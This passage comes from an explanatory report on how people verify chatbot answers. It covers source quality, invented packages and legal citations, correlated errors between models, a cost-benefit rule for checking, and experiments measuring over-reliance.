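GPT-5 did nearly as well as Perplexity on support but cited the weakest sources of the four. Qwen Chat cited better sources than either ChatGPT model but followed them less closely. Xu and colleagues also found that source quality and support were largely independent in Google's summaries, so a reader who checks only one learns little about the other.

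Most of the sources that did not count as credible were of mixed quality, and only 0.7% to 2.3% were unreliable. The unreliable sources clustered in contested subjects. Vykopal and colleagues found about 130 citations of disinformation sites in answers about the war in Ukraine, roughly three quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets. If an assistant accurately repeats a false claim from such a site, the citation still supports the claim. The wording of the question also had a small effect. When the prompt came from someone who already believed the claim, unreliable sources rose from 1.8% to 2.7% of GPT-4o's citations, though the margins of error overlap.

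An answer can also leave out something important even when its sources support every sentence. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of Google's medical summaries, cites earlier research on questions about pregnancy and baby care, which found that the vast majority of summaries left out basic medical safeguards. A parent could open every link beneath such a summary and confirm every sentence without learning about the missing safeguards.

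### Running a test

People can test some claims directly. A programmer can run the code, and anyone can redo a calculation in a spreadsheet. The result doesn't depend on how convincing the answer sounds, and running the test often doesn't require much knowledge.

AI models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. A package is ready-made code that programmers download by name from a public registry. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave each of five recent models about 40,000 programming questions. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models mentioned were invented. Looking up a name in the registry takes seconds and shows whether the package exists.

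A programmer who only confirms that a package exists could still install harmful code, because anyone can register an invented name, attach such code to it and wait for a model to recommend it. Within six months of the study, people had registered about 1% of the invented names, and at least 23 names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware.

A faulty test can also mark a correct answer wrong. Earlier versions of Churilov's study used package lists from 2025 and counted some correct names as invented. Checking the live registries and removing such cases lowered every model's error rate by about a fifth.

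Anthropic suggests writing tests for work other than code. A lawyer might list the rules that every contract must satisfy and compare each AI draft with the list. This can catch omissions as well as errors, if whoever wrote the list thought of them beforehand. The governor will notice the missing comparison group if her checklist for buying teaching materials includes "How did pupils do without it?", but she may not if it covers only cost and trial size.

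### Asking an expert

An expert knows what an answer should contain, so she can notice what is missing. A statistician would quickly ask about a comparison group, but she could not confirm from memory that the trial had 400 pupils. Expert reading and source tracing therefore tend to catch different faults.

Some errors in legal answers are easier for an expert to see. In a further analysis by Manrique and colleagues, only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were correct. The others either did not exist or were the wrong ones for the question. A layperson can look up whether an article of the Colombian labour code exists, but deciding whether it governs a particular dismissal requires legal training, not just careful reading.

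The expert needs to see the original question and the decision that depends on it, along with the answer. Otherwise she may approve a sound reply to the wrong question. Anthropic advises people to work out in advance whom they would ask about subjects outside their own field, and to choose someone who will challenge them rather than someone they merely write to often. Experts can be expensive or hard to reach. A governor with a board meeting tonight may not know any statisticians, and the participants who knew least about a subject were probably also the least likely to know someone who knew it well.

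### Asking the same question again

A user can reword the question, without hinting at the expected reply, and ask it in a new chat, where the earlier answer is not part of the model's input. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong. This check exposes semantic illusions, which are errors that some rewording of the question corrects, but it does not expose confabulations, which no rewording corrects.

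Agreement between the answers is weaker evidence than it seems. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate course had collected from three OpenAI models by putting each question to a model 50 times. The questions came from competition mathematics and a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. In every comparison, answers that a model repeated more often were more likely to be right, but the correlation was modest, between 0.20 and 0.59.

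The largest of the three models, GPT-4.1, was also the most consistent. On 77% of the science cases it gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those repeated answers were wrong. Across all the science cases, its most common answer was wrong 52% of the time, so repetition was almost no evidence that an answer was right. Telling a smaller model to reason step by step made repetition more informative, though 28% of its highly consistent answers were still wrong. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and these questions were hard for it. A repeated answer to an easy question is much more likely to be right, though mainly because the question is easy.

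Asking about the opposite of a claim is a cleverer form of rewording. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested models on pairs of statements of which exactly one was true, for example that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and the user can see this without knowing which one is true. But a model that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one is consistent, so this check doesn't reveal its error. When two models' text answers both accepted a false claim, they also both accepted its opposite in 30% to 78% of cases, and the contradiction test missed the rest.

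### Asking a second model

In ten of the accounts from Anthropic's interviews, people described using a second AI to check the first. This check is less useful when both models make the same mistakes.

Suppose that each of two models gets 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, so that any two wrong answers match. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions and both are right on 81%. They agree on the remaining total of 82%, and the chance that an agreed answer is wrong is 1 ÷ 82, or about 1.2%. Now suppose instead that the second model repeats 60% of the first model's errors, while still getting 10% wrong overall. The results for 1,000 questions are then quite different:

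| | Independent errors | Second model repeats 60% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 860 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 60 |
| Models disagree | 180 | 80 |
| Chance that an agreed answer is wrong | 1.2% | 6.5% |

Agreement still helps in the second case, since it lowers the chance of error from 10% to 6.5%. But the second model exposes only 40 of the first model's 100 errors, where an independent one would expose 90. Its agreement is therefore much less useful, though it reassures the user almost as much.

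How realistic is the 60%? Researchers usually report the correlation between two models' errors, ρ, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the models always err together. For two models with the same error rate *p*, the formula that Gorbett and colleagues use becomes

chance that both are wrong = *p*² + ρ × *p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 10%, repeating 60% of errors corresponds to a ρ of about 0.56. Measured values are somewhat lower. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found averages of 0.33 to 0.39 among nine models from seven families, and *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found 0.38 and 0.46 among 15 newer models. With these values, the formula gives a 4.5% to 5.7% chance that an agreed answer is wrong. This is a rough estimate, because the correlations come from benchmark questions on which the models' error rates were not 10%, but it is much closer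 to 6.5% than to 1.2%.

Adding more models doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. Kohli asked nine models to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The nine verdicts together carried about as much information as those of two independent models. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% expected from independent models of the same accuracy. Some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, since the people also disagreed.

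That defence is harder to make for mathematics. Chen collected answers from 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and found that all of them failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems and 12.7% of a set of hard science questions that they answered in their own words. The mathematics figure represents only 17 problems, and a few of those may have faulty answer keys. Still, wherever the failure is genuine, a user could have asked every model and never seen the right answer.

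People often recommend choosing a second model from a different company, and some evidence supports this. *HalluScore* (2026) reports that for pairs of models from the same family, such as two Claude models, the questions on which they hallucinated overlapped by 62% to 70%, while GPT-5's overlap with most other models was often below 35%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and also found more shared errors between models from the same company. But it also found that more accurate models shared more errors even when their makers and designs differed.

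They also found that, on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both missed a question chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, where chance would give 33%. This 60% is a share of only the questions that both models missed, unlike in the example above, where one model repeats 60% of all the other's errors.

Gorbett and colleagues are more sceptical about mixing model families. They read some verdicts from the models' internal activity rather than their text. With one method of reading that activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. This is because joint errors depend on each model's error rate as well as on the correlation, so an accurate second model from the same family can be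 a better checker than a weak one from another family.

A second model can miss an invented software package because it may invent the same one. In Churilov's study, all five models, from four different companies, invented the same 104 package names. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) reports a similar pattern for another programming language, Rust, where 55% of the invented module names came from more than one model, compared with 25% of other invented items. This is probably because the models' training data have the same gaps. A programmer who asked a second model about one of the 104 names might well be told that the package was fine, but the registry would show that it did not exist.

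Asking a second model is most useful when its answer disagrees with the first. At least one answer is then wrong, and the user knows which claims to check against a source, with a test or with a person.

### The dispute over chatbots as fact-checkers

Many people now use chatbots to check other people's claims. *Fact-check?* (2026) covers 29,294 posts on the social network X that users had asked its chatbot, Grok, to check. Of these, 84.4% had received no Community Note, the platform's name for corrections written by volunteers. Grok typically replied within a minute. Volunteers also wrote notes confirming that 1,557 of the posts were accurate, but X never displays such notes, so readers who wanted to know whether a post was true had little choice but to ask Grok. These figures explain the appeal of chatbots but don't measure Grok's accuracy.

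The main evidence against relying on AI models to check facts comes from DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. They asked 15 models to match the ratings that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization, had given more than 6,000 claims on a six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They scored the models from 0 to 1, giving each rating equal weight, so blind guessing would score at most about 0.17. Without outside help, standard models scored between roughly 0.1 and 0.3.

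Models trained to reason at length scored only 0.06 higher on average, according to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. Web search moderately improved the scores of OpenAI's models, while Google's rarely found relevant pages. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, the best score rose to 0.90. They concluded that the models were limited mainly by access to the right information. Stanford advises ordinary users to be cautious about checking claims with a chatbot, particularly political ones.

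The scores were low partly because the task was hard. A model got no credit for rating a "Mostly true" claim as "True", though a reader might not mind the difference. DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier study in which even GPT-3, a much older model, reached nearly 70% accuracy when it only had to choose between true and false. The 0.90 is less impressive than it looks, because each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, so a model that found the right summary could copy the label. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the assistants that people use at the end of 2026.

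Mike Caulfield, who has taught students to check facts for about fifteen years, takes the opposite view in *We're not taking the fact-checking powers of AI seriously enough*. He describes looking into an error that PolitiFact had reported in Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia. The disputed claim was that physics is traditionally the first award presented at the Nobel Prize ceremony. PolitiFact judged this wrong because the prize for medicine had come first in recent years.

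Caulfield pasted the statement into Claude together with Deep Background, a prompt of about 3,500 words that he wrote to guide a model through fact-checking. Claude replied that Grokipedia was right and linked to the programme of the 2024 ceremony, which he opened. He then ran a second round to challenge the result and a third to investigate PolitiFact's version. Through these rounds he found the source of the confusion, which was that the committees *announce* the medicine prize first, in October, but the physics prize is *presented* first at the ceremony. Finally, he watched the relevant parts of a video of the ceremony. PolitiFact confirmed the order with the Nobel Foundation and corrected its article.

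He argues that calling every AI mistake a hallucination lets people stop investigating. In his experience, most mistakes in search-assisted answers come from merging two different things or trusting poor sources, and a user can often work out what happened. He also thinks that using a model can lead people to questions they had not considered. When he gave Google's AI Mode a picture with a claim about the ancient walls of Benin, the reply cast doubt on the claim and also identified the picture as showing something else.

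The method takes more than one question. In the steps for Deep Background given by AACE, an educational technology association, the user enters a claim of one or two sentences, types "another round" to have the model recheck its work, then asks for a table of sources and a summary of the context. Willison (2025) describes a shorter version, in which Caulfield follows up a doubtful answer by asking for the evidence for and against it. Caulfield acknowledges that the results depend on the tool. The free version of Google's AI Mode got the Nobel question wrong by merging the two orders, while a version costing about $20 a month got it right.

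Much of this disagreement comes from the two sides testing different things. DeVerna and colleagues measured the label a model gives when someone asks once and accepts the answer. Caulfield shows what an expert can do with a better model by asking several rounds of questions and opening the sources. He chose his few cases himself, so they cannot show how often the method works or whether a beginner could use it. They do show that PolitiFact can be wrong. The benchmark treats PolitiFact's ratings as the truth, so a model that correctly disagreed with a mistaken rating would get no credit.

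For someone checking an answer, Stanford's caution is the safer guide when a chatbot gives a verdict without support, though Caulfield's practice better shows how to use a chatbot for checking. He used the model to find out where to look, but relied on the ceremony programme and the video. PolitiFact relied on the Nobel Foundation's staff.

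## When people decide to check

Nobody has time to trace every claim in every answer, so people have to choose which answers to check. A simple cost-benefit rule gives a standard for that choice. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *q* the chance that a check reveals the error, *L* the loss if the error goes unnoticed, and *c* the cost of checking. Someone who doesn't check expects to lose *p* × *L*. Someone who checks pays *c* and still expects to lose *p* × (1 − *q*) × *L* through the errors that the check misses. Checking therefore pays when

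*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

Suppose acting on a wrong answer would cost the governor's school £500 (*L*), a check catches four errors in five (*q*), and checking takes £5 worth of her time (*c*). A check saves £20 on average if the answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, but only £2, less than the check costs, if the chance is 0.5%. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of error is above *c* ÷ (*q* × *L*), which here is 1.25%. If a wrong answer would cost £20,000 instead, that threshold would fall to about 0.03%, or one answer in 3,200.

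The value of *q* depends on the error as well as the check, and is higher for the false pupil count than for the missing comparison group. The rule also does not account for the fact that a check can mislead. If the governor finds a poor website that contradicts a correct answer, she may be worse off than if she had not looked.

She can estimate most of these quantities fairly well, since she knows roughly what her time is worth and how much money is at stake. The chance of error is much harder to estimate, because it varies with the model, the question and whether the chatbot searched the web, and the answer itself offers few clues.

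### How often answers are wrong

Published error rates give a rough idea of *p*. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's AI Overviews. The testers copied their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so the wording resembled what voters type. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026), by the group's founder, reports that 13.9% of answers about how to vote in an October sample were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. Claude's answers to these questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one time in four, and ChatGPT's one time in ten.

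Not all of these errors would have done harm. According to Gardner, 5.9% of voting answers could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going on the wrong day. This figure is better for the rule because *p* should be the chance of an error that would cause the loss *L*. Losing a vote is hard to value in money, but the official election website is free and takes a few minutes to consult, so a 5.9% risk easily justifies opening it.

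Other tests give very different rates. Across all the questions in the October sample, which also covered candidates and their policies, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a May test in which Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, about seven times the October rate. The tests used different questions and partly different chatbots, and they probably counted errors differently too, so the gap doesn't measure how chatbots' accuracy changed between May and October.

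A user can't simply copy one of these percentages into the rule, but all of them are far above the governor's break-even point of 1.25%, which suggests that checking is usually worthwhile for consequential questions of this kind. Testers tend to choose subjects where errors matter or seem likely, so the error rate and the loss are presumably both much lower for everyday requests, such as converting a recipe to grams.

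### Who checked when researchers were watching

If people followed the rule, they would check more often when an answer was more likely to be wrong. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested this by recording what people did. It gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1 and supplied working links. For each participant, it answered three randomly chosen questions correctly and the other three incorrectly. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, press a button that opened a Google search, or go to any other website or chatbot. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

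Chatbots tend to get these questions wrong because sources conflict. One question was which non-primate animals were the first to show that they recognize themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, based on a 2001 study, but a 2006 study of Asian elephants became more famous, and several sources call the elephants the first.

Most participants either checked everything or checked nothing. Not counting AI sources, 82 people consulted outside pages on all six questions, 63 on none, and 54 on some. Whether the chatbot was wrong made no detectable difference to whether they looked. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open a non-AI page, and participants were somewhat more likely to open one when they thought a question was difficult for the chatbot.

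The researchers interpret trust as an attitude people brought to the task, but they measured it afterward. Someone who had looked up six answers and found three of them wrong might well have reported less trust because of that. The same problem affects the difficulty ratings, which participants gave after answering each question. Trust probably does discourage checking, but this experiment can't show how much of the relationship that effect explains.

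The all-or-nothing pattern isn't necessarily irrational either. All six questions asked for an obscure fact and carried the same reward, so a person applying the cost-benefit rule might well make the same decision every time. Participants earned £12.50 an hour plus 10p per question for accuracy. Even if they had known that half the answers were wrong, a perfect check would have gained them only 5p on average, or about 14 seconds' pay. Few checks were worth making for the money alone, so the 82 people who always looked presumably wanted to be right or thought the task required it. The experiment does show that people weren't saving their checks for the wrong answers.

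### Whether the checks worked

Opening more ordinary web pages did not make participants more accurate, whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people anchored on the chatbot's answer, which they had seen first, and accepted a single page that agreed with it. Another possible explanation is that the researchers chose each wrong answer because it was the most common misleading answer in search results. A quick search was therefore likely to turn up pages that repeated it, so *q* in the rule was low. An ordinary search would probably work better on questions where misleading answers are less common online.

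The table shows how participants' attitudes and sources were related to their accuracy, after the researchers accounted for the other factors they measured.

| Participants who… | When the chatbot was right | When the chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| trusted chatbots more | More accurate | Less accurate |
| felt more familiar with the topic | More accurate | Less accurate |
| thought the question harder for the chatbot | Less accurate | More accurate |
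| knew more about chatbots | No significant difference | More accurate |
| consulted more AI sources | More accurate | No significant difference |
| opened more non-AI pages | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Trust and doubt mostly affected how likely people were to accept the chatbot's answer, so trust helped in the half of cases where the chatbot was right, and doubt helped in the half where it was wrong. Each hurt in the other half. Knowledge of chatbots is more promising. Participants rated how well they understood seven terms, including "token" and "hallucination". Those who gave themselves higher ratings did not check more often, but they did better when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because they were better at judging what they found when checking.

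The AI sources included other chatbots and the summaries in search engines. Consulting them was associated with higher accuracy when the first chatbot was right, but had no significant effect when it was wrong, which is when users most need help. Yazan and colleagues still recommend checking with other AI tools, because people who used more of them were more accurate over the whole task. However, a further analysis found that the same person did no better on questions where they consulted more AI sources than usual, so the higher accuracy may come from the kind of people who use several AI tools rather than from the checking.

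Participants rarely followed the links in the chatbot's answers, though these were the quickest way to the evidence. The links accounted for about 20 of the roughly 2,000 non-AI pages they opened, or 1%. Interviews with twenty people who get news from chatbots suggest one reason. In this Northwestern University study, described in the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026), many people scanned the citations for names like CNN or the *New York Times*, often without clicking. Some reasoned that because they trusted CNN, they could trust an answer that cited it.

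Yazan and colleagues also varied the chatbot's manner. About half of the participants had a neutral chatbot, and the others had a warm one, which opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. The warm style did not change how often people checked, but it roughly doubled the odds that they agreed with a wrong answer. The effect on right answers was nearly as large, though it narrowly missed statistical significance, so warmth may make people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it is right or wrong. Participants with the warm chatbot also didn't score significantly worse, so the finding is not yet a very strong reason to be wary of a friendly tone.

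Most people who began the study dropped out after learning they had to install the extension. Those who stayed may care less about privacy than the average person, or be more conscientious, and either could affect how they use a chatbot.

### What people say about their checking

Participants in the same experiment described their checking differently from how they had behaved. When asked afterwards how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 of the 199 described checking under certain conditions, often when an answer sounded wrong, and only 33 said they always checked. But the extension had recorded 82 people consulting non-AI pages on every question. The comparison is inexact because the question about trust was open-ended and people may have been describing their wider habits. Still, it suggests that people check less selectively than they think, and surveys of checking habits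 rely on the same kind of self-description.

The security company F-Secure surveyed 1,500 people in the United States and Britain in April 2026, over a thousand of whom used chatbots. In *AI chatbots* (2026), F-Secure reports that 29.9% of users said they regularly checked answers, 34.6% sometimes did, and 35.5% rarely or never did. Yet 89.5% considered checking fully or mostly their own responsibility. F-Secure sells protection against online risks, so it has some interest in showing that people are careless, but its figures are close to those of earlier surveys. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* cites a survey by the consultancy EY in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified AI content, and another by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy.

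The reasons people gave F-Secure for not checking fit the cost-benefit rule fairly well. The most common reason, given by 37.5%, was having no reliable source to check against, which makes *q* low. Another 34.4% said the answer already looked good enough, which could mean they thought an error was unlikely or the stakes were small. Only 19.2% said checking took too long. In Anthropic's interviews with course participants, lack of knowledge was also a more common obstacle than lack of time.

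When people decide whether to check an answer, they often misjudge how likely it is to be wrong. In F-Secure's survey, 47.3% of users said they don't question a response further if it sounds right. This is an unreliable test because wrong answers usually don't sound wrong.

Some people say they adjust to the stakes. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 11% of participants described trusting a model more or less depending on the situation. One trusted an answer completely if it was acceptable to be wrong, but only "70-80%" if it had to be correct. Higher stakes make a check worthwhile at a lower chance of error. This affects behaviour in much the same way as a higher chance of error would, although the stakes don't make an error more likely. The people in the Northwestern interviews also reported using chatbots to get an overview of a subject while still relying on established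 news outlets for high-stakes stories.

People can also learn to match the check to the task. In *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields*, Nizamani, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 211 undergraduates after each of seven assignments how they had verified AI output. Checking was common in every subject, and most students used more than one method. They ran tests more often on structured tasks and searched the web more often on open-ended ones. Because the students reported soon after the work, their answers are more reliable than general recollections. But they were reporting to a course that had explicitly taught them to assess AI output, so the results are weak evidence of what students do when nobody has asked them to check.

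### Checking and familiarity

People who use chatbots more seem to question them less. In F-Secure's survey, the share who readily accepted answers was 44.1% among weekly users, 56.5% among daily users and 58.1% among those who used a chatbot several times a day. Acceptance varied more with the range of tasks than with the frequency of use. It was 28.6% among people who kept to simple or low-stakes tasks and 59.7% among those who used chatbots for many kinds of task. People with broad uses also checked less, with 41.4% rarely or never checking answers, compared with 25.8% of those with narrower uses.

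F-Secure offers two explanations. People who use a chatbot for many tasks may come to trust it in general, instead of judging it separately on recipes, computer code and medical symptoms. Or people who never checked much may have been more comfortable using chatbots for everything. The company questioned each person only once, so it can't tell which explanation is right or whether anyone's checking declined over time.

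The tracked experiment provides some indirect support for a decline in checking. Participants who used chatbots more often also trusted them more, and those who trusted them more checked less. But frequent users also knew more about chatbots, which helped them when an answer was wrong. A decline in checking is harmful only if people stop checking the answers that need it. An experienced user has become better at checking if they no longer look up the capital of France but still open the source for a trial result.

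People don't reliably become more careful after they encounter an error. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 49% of participants said such experiences had not changed their trust, 20% said it had fallen slightly and 31% said it had fallen significantly. Some of those who reported no change may have been sceptical all along. Others may have treated the error as an exception, which would be accurate if the model was usually right.

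### Why rarer errors are harder to watch for

When errors are rare, checking seldom finds any, so people get little sense that it was worthwhile. The table uses the governor's figures, with a check that catches 80% of errors and a loss of £500. The last column shows how many answers she would have to check for at least an even chance of catching an error.

| Chance that an answer is wrong | Average saving per check | Checks for an even chance of catching one error |
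|---|---|---|
| 5% | £20.00 | 17 |
| 1% | £4.00 | 87 |
| 0.5% | £2.00 | 173 |
| 0.1% | £0.40 | 867 |

Rare errors also make it difficult to learn what *p* is, even for someone who checks. If the governor checks 100 answers with a method that misses one error in five, and she finds no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 3.7% at the usual 95% level of confidence. That is three times her break-even point, yet she may conclude that the chatbot is safe.

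There is good evidence for a related effect when people search images. People looking for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of luggage, miss it more often when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. The problem is probably worse with chatbots because users can decide not to look at all, while a luggage screener has to look at every bag. But opening a source to compare one number takes less sustained vigilance than watching a stream of images.

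The tracked experiment can't show how far the effect carries over, because the chatbot was wrong half the time for everyone. Researchers would need to vary the error rate and see whether people check less, or miss more, as it falls. The results do show that frequent errors don't guarantee alertness. Participants were no more likely to open non-AI pages towards the end of the task than at the beginning, even though most had seen several wrong answers by then. Nobody had told them which answers were wrong, so they could respond only to the errors they noticed.

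People who check less because the model has improved can still end up with fewer errors. If 5% of answers are wrong and the governor checks every answer, 1% of all answers still contain errors afterwards. Suppose she then gets a better chatbot and stops checking. If its error rate is 0.5%, she is better off, and by the cost-benefit rule she was right to stop. If its error rate is 2%, twice as many errors reach her as before. Her bigger risk is that the habit of not checking, formed on £500 questions, will carry over to a £20,000 one, where even a 0.5% error rate is far above the break-even point.

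### Invented citations in court

Court filings are a good test of whether high stakes are enough to make people check. A lawyer who cites a case that doesn't exist risks a fine, embarrassment and harm to the client. Looking up a case in a legal database takes a few minutes and almost always exposes an invented one. If citing an invented case leads to a $10,000 loss and looking up each citation costs $10 of a lawyer's time, checking is worthwhile whenever more than one citation in a thousand is invented.

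Many people still file briefs that cite invented cases. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of legal decisions in cases where generative AI produced fake citations or other hallucinated material. It held 2,334 cases in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The judge in *Mata v. Avianca* fined two lawyers over a brief of this kind in 2023. That case was widely publicized, so most of those who came later had some chance to learn from it.

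Penalties can be heavy. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge penalized a California attorney for relying on fictitious or inaccurate citations in three filings. The judge barred the attorney from representing the plaintiffs in an insurance dispute and ordered the attorney to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's legal costs. Even lawyers who have been caught, and so know that their citations are unreliable and being read closely, don't always check them properly. Masnick (2026), on the technology site Techdirt, describes how lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, submitted fake cases and then filed a corrected brief that contained more of them.

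Nadia Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the decisions in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves rather than lawyers, often because they can't get one. They may not know that chatbots invent cases, or where to look one up, so a check that is easy for an attorney could be difficult for them. Their failures show that having a lot to lose does little to make people check if they underestimate the chance of error or have no practical way to do it.

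The database also can't show how common the failure is, because it includes only cases in which a court noticed the problem. It leaves out the many people who checked their citations and removed the false ones. Charlotin thinks the total is not large, all things considered. The cases show that high stakes don't guarantee a check, but lawyers may still check their filings far more often than they check a chatbot's restaurant recommendations.

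The number of new cases appears to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far in the fourth, with more than five weeks of that quarter left. In Britain the count was still rising in the autumn. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases on 28 October, up from 76 eight weeks earlier in his *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026).

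Charlotin attributes the overall fall in cases mostly to better models and tools. That is plausible, but the number of cases depends on how many people use AI for their filings, how often it invents a citation, how often they check, and how often the court notices. If models now invent far fewer citations, the total could fall even if lawyers check less carefully.

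## What experiments show about over-reliance

People who don't look an answer up still have to decide whether to accept it. Experimenters study this decision by giving people some right and some wrong advice and recording how they respond. In recent experiments with chatbots, people accepted most of the wrong answers they received. This result needs careful interpretation, because people also accepted most of the right answers, and chatbots in ordinary use are wrong much less often than the ones in these experiments.

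### Counting right and wrong answers separately

The most direct measures are two rates:

over-reliance rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ wrong answers received

under-reliance rate = right answers rejected ÷ right answers received

Suppose a chatbot gives two school governors the same 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and each governor accepts 80. The first accepts all the right answers and none of the wrong ones, so her rates of over-reliance and under-reliance are both zero. The second accepts 64 right answers and 16 of the 20 wrong ones, so her over-reliance rate is 80% and her under-reliance rate is 20%, the same as she would get on average by choosing 80 answers at random. An experimenter who recorded only how often each governor agreed with the chatbot could not tell them apart.

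A trust score is even less informative. It usually comes from a questionnaire that asks how dependable people find a system, and both governors might give the chatbot four out of five. Raees and Papangelis note that people can trust a system highly because it agrees with them. Of the 22 studies in their review, 13 measured over-reliance but only 8 measured under-reliance, so the research is better at detecting too much reliance than too little.

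Even the two rates can mislead, because agreement may be a coincidence. A governor who already believed that the trial had 4,000 pupils would accept the chatbot's false figure without being influenced by it. Most researchers therefore ask for an answer first, then show the advice, then ask for a final answer. This allows two further measures, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023:

relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's right answer ÷ cases where the person was wrong and the AI right

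relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ cases where the person was right and the AI wrong

When the answer is a number, researchers can also measure how far a person moves toward the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If a governor expects the reading programme to raise scores by 2 points, gets an estimate of 8 from the chatbot and settles on 5, she has moved halfway from her estimate to the chatbot's. She has therefore given the advice a weight of 0.5. The weight doesn't show whether she was right to change her estimate.

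Researchers developed most of these measures for systems that give a single recommendation. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that the measures suit chatbots poorly, because an answer can be partly right and a conversation can influence someone over many turns. For example, a governor who rejects the advice to buy but repeats the figure of 4,000 to her board has relied on only part of the answer. Experiments avoid this problem by using questions with one short answer, which makes reliance easy to count but leaves out much of what people ask chatbots.

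Concern about over-reliance on automation predates chatbots. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, aviation researchers first described automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* explains that the term also covers failing to act because a system gave no prompt.

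### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people in total. Participants tried seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

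Participants with access to a chatbot running on GPT-4o could consult it on each puzzle or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked without a chatbot and solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Another 238 people had one. They solved 71.0% of the puzzles on which it was set to be right, a gain of 25 points, and 31.5% of those on which it was set to be wrong, a loss of 14 points. (The paper's abstract gives the loss as 15.)

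These averages understate the effect of consulting the chatbot, because people consulted it on only about half of the puzzles. Assuming the chatbot had no effect when people didn't open it, consulting it raised accuracy by about 46 points when it was right and lowered accuracy by about 27 points when it was wrong.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after every puzzle. Their confidence was higher when the chatbot was available, by about the same amount whether the chatbot was right or wrong.

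Some accounts of this research report that people accepted 80% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while others report 73.2%. Both figures are in the paper, and both count only puzzles on which the participant consulted the chatbot. The 80% figure, 79.8% before rounding, comes from the first experiment. The 73.2% figure pools all three experiments, including one in which some participants earned money for right answers and learned immediately when they had made a mistake.

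In the first experiment, people accepted 92.7% of the right answers, compared with 79.8% of the wrong ones. To see how little protection that difference gives, suppose the governor accepts and rejects answers at those rates, and her chatbot is wrong on 50 answers out of 1,000:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 950 right answers | 881 | 69 |
| 50 wrong answers | 40 | 10 |

She rejects about seven right answers for every wrong one she catches. Of the answers she accepts, 4.3% are wrong, barely less than the 5% she would get by accepting everything.

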